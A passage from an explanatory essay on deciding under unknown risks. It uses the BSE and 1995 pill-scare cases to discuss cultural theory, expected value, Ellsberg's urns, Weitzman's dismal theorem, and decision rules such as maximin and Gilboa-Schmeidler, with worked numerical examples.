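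Many women stopped taking the pill instead. Adams cites an estimated 8,000 extra abortions, while The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* put the number at about 14,000, with 12,500 extra births.

The best check on Adams's figure comes from *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011), which compared conceptions just before and just after the warning, assuming the two groups of women were otherwise alike. Over the next five months conceptions rose by about 7 per cent, abortions by 9 per cent and births by 6 to 7 per cent, mostly among women under 25 and those of lower socioeconomic status. With roughly 150,000 abortions a year in England and Wales, a 9 per cent rise means about 5,600 extra over five months, or 13,500 if it lasted a year. Adams's figure is therefore plausible, and may be too low.

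Adams was less accurate about the clots. He said in 1998 that later research had cast doubt on any additional risk from the newer pills, and Del Bono and colleagues went further, calling the original findings disproved. But the evidence at the time was divided, suspiciously, by who had paid for the studies. According to *A Tale as Old as Time*, by the end of 1998 three major studies without money from the pill's manufacturers had found a higher risk, and three sponsored studies had not.

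The original finding has held up. Britain's medicines regulator, in *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), reported good evidence that the risk of clots depends on the hormone in the pill. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* gives figures of 5 to 7 clots a year per 10,000 women on pills with the older hormone levonorgestrel, and 9 to 12 on those with gestodene or desogestrel. The figure is about 2 for women who do not take the pill, and about 20 for women who are pregnant or have just given birth. The committee was right that the newer pills carried more risk, but its warning led thousands of women to become pregnant, which was more dangerous than taking the pill.

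### Four ways to fill the gap

Adams argues that when scientists can't supply the odds, people rely on beliefs they already held about nature and society. He takes his account of these beliefs from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and from a later book that Wildavsky wrote with Michael Thompson and Richard Ellis.

Their theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly a person belongs to a close-knit body such as a sect or a regiment. "Grid" is how far rules imposed from outside limit what the person may do. High and low values of each give four types:

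| Type | Group and grid | Presumption about an unproven danger | View of nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Both low | Safe until someone proves it dangerous | Robust, like a ball at the bottom of a cup |
| Egalitarian | High group, low grid | Dangerous until someone proves it safe | Fragile, like a ball balanced on an upturned cup |
| Hierarchist | Both high | Manageable, if experts set the rules | Stable within limits, like a ball in a hollow with a rim |
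| Fatalist | Low group, high grid | None, because nothing can be done | Unpredictable |

Individualists and egalitarians disagree about who has the burden of proof, and no amount of inconclusive evidence can settle that. Adams found all four types in the beef debate. An individualist columnist asked for the odds so that he could "take it on the chin". Egalitarians saw BSE as a punishment for unnatural farming. Ministers, as hierarchists, reassured the public and commissioned more research. Adams's example of a fatalist is the *Sun* newspaper, which led with Princess Diana's legal bills on the day every other paper led with BSE.

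These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Adams chose the quotations and decided which category each belonged in. For example, Hogg's statement that beef was safe counts as hierarchist because he was a minister, but it might have counted as individualist if a butcher had said it.

### How well the types predict what people fear

*Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) tested the theory in Norfolk, in eastern England. The main sample was 131 residents of Norwich, who each spent about an hour rating 13 risks, including nuclear power, car driving and microwave ovens. The researchers also scored each resident on all four outlooks, using their responses to general statements about society.

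The outlooks correlated only weakly with the fears that the theory predicts. They explained at most 14 per cent of the variation in how people rated a risk. Predicting each person's rating from these scores would give errors only about 7 per cent smaller than predicting the average for everyone. A rival approach asks people about features of each danger, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm could reach future generations. It explained up to 50 per cent of the variation, which cuts the errors by about 29 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair to the cultural theory, because the rival questions may partly measure the fear they are supposed to explain. A person who already fears nuclear power will probably also describe it as unfair and uncontrollable.

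The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was harsher about the cultural scales, which usually explained 10 per cent or less of the variation in his surveys. In a 2000 review he reported that people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fears together explained 30 to 40 per cent. Attitude to a technology is close to what he wanted to predict, but this does not affect his low figures for the cultural scales.

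Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, has produced the strongest evidence for the theory. In a study published in 2011, he, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 Americans the credentials of a fictional scientist and an extract from his book. The credentials were the same for everyone, but half the participants read an extract that called climate change an established danger, and half read one that called the evidence unsettled. When the scientist called it a danger, people with individualist and hierarchical values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian and communal values to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the second group were over 50 points less likely than the first to accept him.

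Kahan's results and Sjöberg's are compatible. Kahan compared people with opposed values on a subject that already divided American political parties, so party loyalty may explain some of the gap. Sjöberg and the Norfolk team looked at whole samples and at many risks, most of them less political. Kahan also used two scales instead of four types, so he did not test the fatalists.

The theorists disagree about what a test should look for. Marris and colleagues explain that Douglas tended to think people keep one outlook throughout their lives, while Thompson thought they change outlook between, say, work and home. Adams agrees with Thompson that an average person can fit any of the types, depending on circumstances. On that view, a questionnaire filled in at home can't refute the theory, but the theory also can't predict much about a person. It is more useful as a list of arguments that a regulator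 should expect to hear.

### Trust and open debate

Most people can't check a claim about prions or blood clots, so they have to decide whom to believe. Adams cites a British survey in which 7 per cent would trust the government to tell them the truth about risks, and 80 per cent would trust environmental organisations. The Norwich questionnaire asked almost the same question, so these figures may come from the same 131 people and should not be taken to represent the whole country. Adams blames secretive committees and past cover-ups for the government's low figure. Just Food notes that Britain later set up a separate Food Standards Agency in response to the BSE crisis. The inquiry had cleared the agriculture ministry of favouring farmers, but shoppers could not easily verify that while one ministry looked after both farming and food.

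According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry advised taking reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and being open about those risks. In 1990 a minister could have said that nobody knew whether people could catch BSE, that slaughterhouses had to remove the riskiest parts of cattle as a precaution, and that the advice would change if scientists found human cases. Such a statement might have reduced beef sales, but they fell in 1996 anyway.

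Openness can also do harm, as it did in 1995. Adams compares a scientist's "don't know" to an ink blot, in which some people see reassurance and others catastrophe. Calman's advice to keep taking the pill was clear, but it came with an urgent announcement, and women could reasonably wonder why officials were hurrying if there was no need to act. A better warning would have begun with the absolute numbers and the instruction to keep taking the pill until a doctor had arranged a replacement. France had a similar uproar in December 2012, after a young woman who had suffered a stroke while taking a third-generation pill filed a lawsuit, according to *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*.

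Adams and Thompson advised Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to include all sides in its decisions. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* reports their conclusion that attempts to manage risk are unlikely to succeed if they exclude significant stakeholders or ignore the rewards of taking risks. Kahan's work suggests that who speaks in these discussions matters as well as what they say. In a 2010 experiment on attitudes to a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, he and his colleagues found that Americans with opposing values disagreed less about it when experts who seemed to share their values argued for the side participants did not expect them to take.

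A well-run debate in 1988 could have established whether shoppers would object to having cattle brains and spinal cords removed from their pies while scientists investigated whether BSE infects people, a question that debate could not answer. Southwood, who had thought an offal ban unworkable, might have learned that it was feasible.

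## Why expected value gives little guidance when the odds are unknown

In 1988, when British ministers were deciding whether to keep cattle brains out of pies, nobody could offer even a rough probability that the meat would harm someone. By 1997, when the government banned beef on the bone, its advisers could. Adams said in his 1998 lecture that in cases like the first, where scientists cannot even quote odds, "the optimising models of the economist are of little use". These models calculate the expected value of each option and select the option with the highest.

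Adams did not spell out an argument for this, but there is a simple one:

1. An expected-value calculation needs a probability for each outcome.
2. For a virtual risk, the evidence does not support any single probability. It leaves a credible range, which is the set of probabilities it does not rule out.
3. The best option at one end of the credible range is not the best option at the other end.
4. Therefore the calculation does not choose an option.

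The first two premises follow from the definitions of expected value and virtual risk. But the best option changes within the credible range only in some decisions, and we can identify those only by doing the arithmetic for each one. Adams's remark is too broad because he skipped this arithmetic.

### A product to permit, pilot or ban

Suppose a company wants to sell a new product that some scientists think is harmful. Permitting sales would gain society 10 units (say, millions of pounds) if the product is harmless and lose it 1,000 if the product is harmful. A pilot would expose fewer people, so society would gain 2 or lose 20. With a ban, society would gain and lose nothing.

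Let p be the probability that the product is harmful. Permitting it has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, which simplifies to 10 − 1,010p.

| Option | Expected value | If p = 0.0001 | If p = 0.02 | If p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 10 − 1,010p | 9.90 | −10.20 | −40.50 |
| Pilot | 2 − 22p | 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.90 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The break-even probability of two options is the probability of harm, p, at which their expected values are equal. For permitting and piloting, 10 − 1,010p = 2 − 22p, so p is 8/988, or about 0.0081. For piloting and banning, 2 − 22p = 0, so p is about 0.091. The government should therefore permit the product if the chance of harm is below roughly 1 in 120, ban it if the chance is above 1 in 11, and run a pilot in between. These calculations leave out the value of what the government would learn from a pilot, which would make piloting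 more attractive.

If the credible probabilities range from 0.0001 to 0.05, permitting is best at the low end and piloting is best at the high end, so we can't use expected value to choose between them. We can still rule out a ban, because the pilot has a higher expected value than a ban at every probability in the range.

Now suppose chemists discover that the product belongs to a family of substances of which between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 are harmful. The credible range for p shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.05. The risk is still virtual, because scientists still can't agree on a probability. But the pilot is the best option for every p in that range, so an economist's model gives a clear answer without agreed odds.

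The ends of a credible range are judgements too, and experts may dispute them. But a bound can be quite wrong without changing the decision. In this example, the pilot would still be the preferred option if the lower bound were half as high or the upper bound 1.8 times as high. Break-even probabilities also show which disagreements are worth resolving. If the range is 0.0001 to 0.05, research that cuts the upper bound to 0.03 would not change the decision, but cutting it to 0.008 would settle the decision in favour of permitting.

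The method is only as reliable as the values assigned to the outcomes. If the loss from a harmful product were 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the pilot stayed the same, the break-even probability of harm between permitting and piloting would fall from 0.0081 to 0.0008. People who agree about the odds can therefore reach different decisions if they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

### The reply that everyone acts on some probability

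The philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage, three founders of modern decision theory, would have denied that the government lacks a probability. They treated probability as a degree of belief and thought that choices reveal it. If a woman will pay at most 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the product proves harmful, her degree of belief that it is harmful is about 0.3.

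Choices reveal probabilities only if they are consistent. De Finetti's test of consistency was whether a person's bets could guarantee a loss. Suppose a man will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the product is harmful, and another 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it is harmless. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever happens. His two degrees of belief, 0.6 each, add up to 1.2, and he can avoid this kind of loss only if they add up to 1.

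Savage's 1954 book starts from rules for choosing. One is that a person can rank all the options consistently, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result when a particular event happens, the size of that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two insurance policies pay the same amount after a fire, a buyer should choose between them by what they pay after floods and thefts. Savage proved that anyone who obeys these rules and a few others chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility, which is expected value measured by how much the chooser cares about each outcome.

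In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating a chooser's probabilities as a psychological measurement and made them a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility. So the argument applies even to a minister who truthfully says that no probability comes to mind.

In the product example, a government that maximises expected value and permits the product is acting as if p were below 0.0081. If it bans the product, it is acting as if p were above 0.091. It has to do something, so refusing to name a probability only makes the implied one harder to criticise. If the government permits one product and bans another when the evidence and the stakes are the same for both, it is also being inconsistent. Whatever p is, it could have done better by applying the best option for that p to both products.

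This is a good reason for regulators to work out the probabilities that their decisions imply and compare them. It also shows a gap in Adams's argument. He wrote in *How do we rate our chances?* that a frequentist, who treats probabilities as frequencies, can do little to help people manage virtual risks. That is fair, but Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage offered a different kind of help.

### "We simply do not know"

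In the article *The General Theory of Employment*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette, life expectancy and the weather with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for the war or the copper price, and that "we simply do not know." He accepted that people often act as if they had calculated the odds, but he did not think this meant they knew them.

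People still have to act when the odds are unknown, so they fall back on habits. They assume that the future will resemble the present, that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and that the majority knows better than they do. Keynes warned that judgements with so little basis can change suddenly and violently. British beef sales fell in a similar way in March 1996, when years of reassurance that beef was safe ended in a day.

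In 1937 a bookmaker could have offered odds on a European war, and Ramsey's followers would say that those odds were a probability. Keynes would not have been persuaded, because he was asking what the odds were based on, and a willingness to bet doesn't show that.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that are not consistent with any set of probabilities. One of his examples has two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. The first urn has an unknown mixture, and the second has exactly 50 of each. A player wins $100 for drawing the colour named in the bet.

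Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But whether they are betting on red or black, they would rather draw from the second urn than the first. If these choices reflected the probabilities people assign, red and black in the first urn would each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because every ball is one or the other. Ellsberg pointed out that these choices contradict Knight's claim that someone who does not know the mixture must treat the chances as equal.

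His other example tests the sure-thing principle directly. A single urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The table shows what four bets pay, in dollars:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People commonly prefer A to B, and D to C. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring D to C implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities satisfies both conditions. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so yellow should not affect either choice.

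A and D are attractive because their odds are known. A wins one time in three and D two times in three, while the chance of winning with B could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg called this quality of the information "ambiguity", and said it was greatest where evidence was scanty, unreliable or conflicting, which is a fair description of the evidence on a virtual risk. To avoid ambiguity, many people would still choose the second of the two urns if it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, but they switch if its odds get much worse.

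Ellsberg gathered these answers informally by asking people about imaginary bets, but he cited an almost identical experiment in which the economist John Chipman found the same pattern. Half a century later, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) described this aversion to unknown odds as ubiquitous.

Breaking Savage's rules could still be a common mistake. Ellsberg reported that the economist Paul Samuelson kept to the rules, and that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought people who broke them needed more practice. But when Ellsberg showed people that their choices conflicted with the rules, many of them, including Savage, decided to keep their choices.

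In the two-urn problem, a player who may choose the colour can toss a coin and bet on red in the first urn if it lands heads, or black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the unknown mixture, just as in the second urn, so avoiding the first urn looks less reasonable. Ellsberg knew of this trick and excluded it by never letting people choose both the colour and the urn.

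But a coin toss can't remove the uncertainty about the product. If the government tosses a coin to decide whether to permit or ban it, the expected value is 5 − 505p, which still depends on p. Tossing a coin works for the urn because red and black are symmetrical, whereas the possibilities that a product is harmful or harmless are not.

### A consistent number and a supported one

Ellsberg's urns do not prove that it is rational to break Savage's rules, and he did not claim that they did. But someone who fully accepts the rules must still decide which probability to use, without any help from the rules. Two advisers can both be consistent when one puts the chance that a product is harmful at 0.001 and recommends permitting it, and the other puts the chance at 0.03 and recommends a pilot.

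If an analyst chooses between them by averaging over the credible range of 0.0001 to 0.05, the decision depends on how the analyst expresses ignorance. If every probability in the range gets the same weight, the average is 0.025 and the pilot comes out well ahead. But the range covers several orders of magnitude, so another analyst could just as reasonably give equal weight to each tenfold step, with as much on the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 as on the step from 0.001 to 0.01. The average is then 0.0080, and permitting comes out ahead by 1.89 to 1.82. Both analysts have the same evidence, and neither has broken any of Savage's rules.

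Savage's defenders can reply that a careful adviser does not pick a number arbitrarily. The adviser can imagine drawing a ball from an urn in which 1 ball in 100 is red, ask whether a red ball is more likely than harm from the product, and adjust the proportion of red balls until the two seem equally likely. This exercise is useful, but it measures what the adviser believes, and someone with conflicting studies and no tested model may find that several proportions seem about right.

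Whether a belief about the odds is enough to act on depends on who is choosing. A person deciding whether to eat beef can act on a hunch, but a government imposes its decision on people with different hunches, so it owes them a reason for using a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.03. The stakes also matter. Ellsberg's imaginary cautious chooser says of his own best guess, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but wants to know more when the stakes are high. A regulator with thousands of small decisions to make can do well with best guesses because errors in different directions partly cancel out, but this helps little when a government faces one decision that could go disastrously wrong.

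So the reply shows only that a government can do the calculation whenever someone supplies a number. The evidence may still give no support to that number or to the resulting recommendation.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The difficulty is worst when a harm is extremely unlikely but extremely large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness was worth any earthly stake.

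In a simple version, a stranger asks for £5 and threatens to use secret powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks there is only a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he could and would do this. The stranger then says he will kill 10<sup>30</sup> people. Multiplying the two gives 10 billion expected deaths, so anyone who follows expected value should hand over the money. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the stranger can name a bigger number.

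One answer is that larger threats are less believable. This works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, and no evidence shows that it does. Another is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then a factory could impose a risk just under the threshold on each of a million people and ignore all of it. A third is that paying might also cause a disaster, perhaps by encouraging the stranger. This is sensible, but the decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that no one can estimate.

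Regulators can face a more credible version of the same problem. Suppose a critic says that permitting the product has a minute chance of destroying civilisation, a loss of 10<sup>12</sup> in the units of the example. If the chance is 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, the expected loss is 100, ten times the most the product could gain. If the chance is 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>, the expected loss is only 1. No toxicologist could tell these two probabilities apart, and the chance that the safety argument contains a mistake is probably larger than either.

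### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A mugger can be dismissed as a crank, but the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result from ordinary statistics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up now to protect future consumption, meaning what later generations will have to live on.

Economists often describe the uncertain growth of consumption with a bell curve. If they know the curve's width, usually measured by its standard deviation, extreme disasters are so unlikely that they hardly affect the expected value. In practice they have to estimate the width from limited data, and it might be greater than they think, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely. The chance of growth at least five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million when the width is known, but about 1 in 3,700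 when it is estimated from only ten observations. Statisticians call this a fat tail. More data make it thinner, but it always falls away more slowly than the tail of a bell curve.

Weitzman's argument also assumes that a little extra consumption matters more to people who have less. In the formula economists commonly use, the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his model, worse disasters are less likely, but the value of extra consumption rises faster than their probability falls. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

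Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. The minimum depends on how much people would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. Studies of how people trade money against their own risk of death suggest that they value their lives at about 100 times their consumption, and Weitzman thought the value for civilisation was presumably much higher.

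He gave an example in which civilisation has a value of 1,000 and there is a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Under the formula, people should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid it. At the same odds, the formula gives 33 per cent for a value of 100 and 98 per cent for a value of 10,000. Even agreed odds would not settle this decision, because nobody has a good way of measuring what civilisation is worth.

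William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, disagreed. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that analysts should choose their probability distributions carefully, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he objected that under Weitzman's formula, humanity would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinous. If the loss is enormous but finite, a small enough probability makes the expected loss negligible.

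Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. His simplified version uses a number that measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. The infinity appears only if people's aversion to risk, on a standard scale, exceeds that number by more than one. Using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated the number at about 2.4 for the worst collapses and 4.2 for all disasters. With a value of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, whereas Weitzman had suggested that about 2 was plausible.

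This is good evidence about national economic collapses, but weaker evidence about a global one. A ruined country can import food and borrow money from intact ones, and the records of the past 60 years can't include a disaster that ruined every country. Nordhaus admitted that climate shocks are different, but thought it hard to see how their economic effects could match those of the Second World War, a judgement about the part of the range where there are no data.

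Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how hot the planet might get. Weitzman had averaged the extreme estimates from 22 studies to get a 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 7°C. Nordhaus pointed out that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the extremes of the combined evidence. He used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C, but a limit on temperature does not by itself limit the damage. Later research favoured lower figures, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was very likely to be between 2 and 5°C.

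Weitzman had made a similar point in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his answer to the first version of the criticism. He observed that almost any curve can be made to fit the modest damage that economists expect from slight warming, but that these curves give hugely different results for extreme warming. Toxicologists have the same trouble when they extend a curve from large doses to small ones. Weitzman added that Nordhaus, who criticised the formula for its extreme results, had used it in his own models. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

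The infinity does come from particular assumptions, as Nordhaus argued, but Weitzman was right that removing it leaves an answer that depends on other assumptions no easier to test. An analyst can at least check whether a given decision has this problem. Nordhaus imagines a government deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. It first considers only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century, and sets a limit of 100 metres. It then includes earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years, and so on. The rarest earthquakes can be ignored if the limit settles down, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the calculation has no stable answer.

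The product passes this test if its worst possible loss is 1,000, and fails if nobody can say how large the loss might be. Even then, the choice depends on how the options differ. Nordhaus noted that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a catastrophe that is equally likely whether the government permits, pilots or bans the product reduces the value of all three options by the same amount, so the break-even probabilities do not change.

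## Decision rules that work without a single probability

Expected value cannot determine whether to permit the product or pilot it when the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.05, but other decision rules can. Some use no probabilities, while others use every probability in the credible range.

### Four rules that ignore probability

Suppose the government has no idea how likely the product is to cause harm. Permitting it gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it is harmful. A pilot gains 2 or loses 20, and a ban gives 0 in either case.

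The simplest rule is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The government finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Here it bans the product, because the worst outcome of a ban is 0, compared with −20 and −1,000 for the other two options.

Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the product is harmless, permitting it is best, so the regret is 8 for a pilot and 10 for a ban. If the product is harmful, a ban is best, so the regret is 20 for a pilot and 1,000 for permitting. The government again picks the ban, because its largest regret is only 10.

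A much older rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under it, the government treats harm and safety as equally likely and then calculates expected values as usual.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The government chooses a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies each option's best outcome by the weight and its worst outcome by one minus the weight, and adds the two.

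| Rule | Permit | Pilot | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −20 | 0 | Ban |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | Ban |
| Laplace (equal chances) | −495 | −9 | 0 | Ban |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.8 on the best case | −192 | −2.4 | 0 | Ban |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.95 on the best case | −40.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Pilot |

Under Hurwicz's rule, the government runs a pilot only if the weight on the best case is above 0.909, and permits the product only if it is above 0.992. These thresholds equal one minus the break-even probabilities of harm, 0.091 and 0.0081, because permitting and piloting both do best when the product is harmless. The weight on the best case therefore enters the calculation in the same way as the probability that the product is harmless, and a government that chooses a weight of 0.95 acts as if the chance of harm were 5 per cent.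 Hurwicz's defenders can reply that the weight expresses a temperament, not a belief about the product. But the government would still have to explain to more cautious citizens why its temperament should decide.

### Objections to the four rules

The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and a much better one in Chicago that he can take only if he flies there. The plane might crash, so under maximin he should take the dull job. Harsanyi added that nobody who took the rule seriously could ever cross a street.

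One reply is that the traveller knows plane crashes are rare, whereas maximin is meant for people who don't know the odds. John Rawls, the philosopher Harsanyi was criticising, accepted the rule only under special conditions of this kind. But maximin also ignores everything except the worst outcomes, a defect this reply does not address. Maximin would ban the product even if it stood to gain a million units when harmless and lose only one when harmful, which is hard to defend unless losing that one unit would be unbearable.

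Minimax regret does take account of missed gains. If the harmless product were worth 2,000 instead of 10, the largest regret would be 2,000 for a ban and 1,000 for permitting, so the government would permit it. But the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose an official also proposes subsidising the product, which would gain 30 if the product is harmless and lose 5,000 if it is harmful. The largest regrets are now 5,000 for the subsidy, 1,000 for permitting, 30 for the ban and 28 for the pilot. Adding the subsidy has changed the choice from a ban to a pilot, although the results of both have not changed.

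Savage's defenders can say that a missed opportunity is a real loss, so a newly discovered opportunity should count. This is reasonable if the government could actually have chosen the subsidy, but not if someone put the subsidy on the list to make the pilot look better. Officials who use the rule should therefore first remove any option they would never choose.

Laplace's rule depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. An analyst who lists one way for the product to be harmful and eleven ways for it to be harmless would put the chance of harm at 1 in 12 and run a pilot. Harm and safety lack the symmetry of the two colours in Ellsberg's urn, so nothing makes one list more correct than another.

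All four rules also ignore evidence. Specialists in the example may disagree about whether the chance of harm is 0.0001 or 0.05, but none thinks it is 0.9. Maximin and minimax regret give the same answer whether or not the evidence rules out 0.9.

### Using the whole credible range

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), combined maximin with expected value. Under their rule, the government calculates the expected value of an option at every probability in a set and notes the lowest result. After doing this for each option, it chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. In symbols, the value of an option f is:

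J(f) = min { E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)] : P in C }

C is the set of probabilities, u measures how much the chooser cares about each outcome, and E<sub>P</sub> is the expected value calculated with probability P. In the product example, expected value is linear in p, so only the two ends of the range need checking.

Savage's regret rule can use the range too. At each probability in the range, an option's regret is the gap between its expected value and the highest expected value available. The government then picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

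| Rule, with p between 0.0001 and 0.05 | Permit | Pilot | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected value | −40.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Pilot |
| Largest regret | 41.4 | 7.9 | 9.9 | Pilot |

Both rules now lead to the pilot, whereas maximin and minimax regret led to the ban. The outcomes haven't changed, and the only new information is that p is at most 0.05. Maximin is equivalent to using the lowest expected value when p can be anywhere from 0 to 1, as if harm could still be certain. Scientists who can't agree on a probability can therefore still change the decision by agreeing on an upper limit.

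If the lower end of the probability range stays at 0.0001, the lowest-expected-value rule selects the pilot when the upper end is between 0.0081 and 0.091, while the regret rule selects it when the upper end is between 0.016 and 0.54. The regret rule is less sensitive to the upper end because it also includes what society would lose by banning a product that is almost certainly safe.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, started from conditions on how people choose and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if following the formula. They weakened a standard condition called independence, which is related to the sure-thing principle. Under independence, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third option, for example by tossing a coin. They require this only when the third option's result is certain, because mixing in an uncertain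 option may cancel some of the uncertainty. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

The formula accounts for the choices that broke Savage's rules in Ellsberg's experiment with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, the lowest expected values of bets A, B, C and D are about $33, $0, $33 and $67. Someone who follows the formula therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

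But this does not show that regulators should follow the rule. In the theorem, C is the set of probabilities that explains a person's choices, and it may be narrower than the credible range. Using the whole credible range as C is a further decision, and a very cautious one. The rule gives permitting the product the same value whether the range is 0.0001 to 0.05 or 0.02 to 0.05, because only the highest probability of harm affects the result. An optimistic expert who thinks p is 0.0001 can fairly complain that society loses 7.9 units of expected value by choosing the pilot.

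*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two tests for choosing one option over another. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the range. It is subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Choosing the pilot over the ban passes both tests, so a minister can defend it to every expert whose probability is in the range. Choosing the pilot over permitting the product passes only the second, so the minister has to defend both the arithmetic and the caution of comparing options by their lowest expected utility.

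### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at between 10 and 80 per cent, and who knows that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
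| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. But the lowest expected value of A is −$5, at an 80 per cent chance of rain, and the lowest for B is −$7.50, at 10 per cent. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value therefore rejects both and gives up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single probability of rain would accept at least one, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent and B is worth taking if it is above 40 per cent.

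One of several repairs Elga considers is for the person to bet as if the chance of rain were 45 per cent, the midpoint of the range. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, a precision the evidence did not support. Another repair is to narrow the range after each choice, so that rejecting A commits the person to thinking rain is at least 60 per cent likely. Elga objects that choosing a bet is no evidence about the weather.

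The person could instead plan to take B after rejecting A. Elga replies that B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered A beforehand, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. This is a good argument that refusing B is not the mistake, but refusing A may be, because someone who knows that B is coming should consider it when deciding about A.

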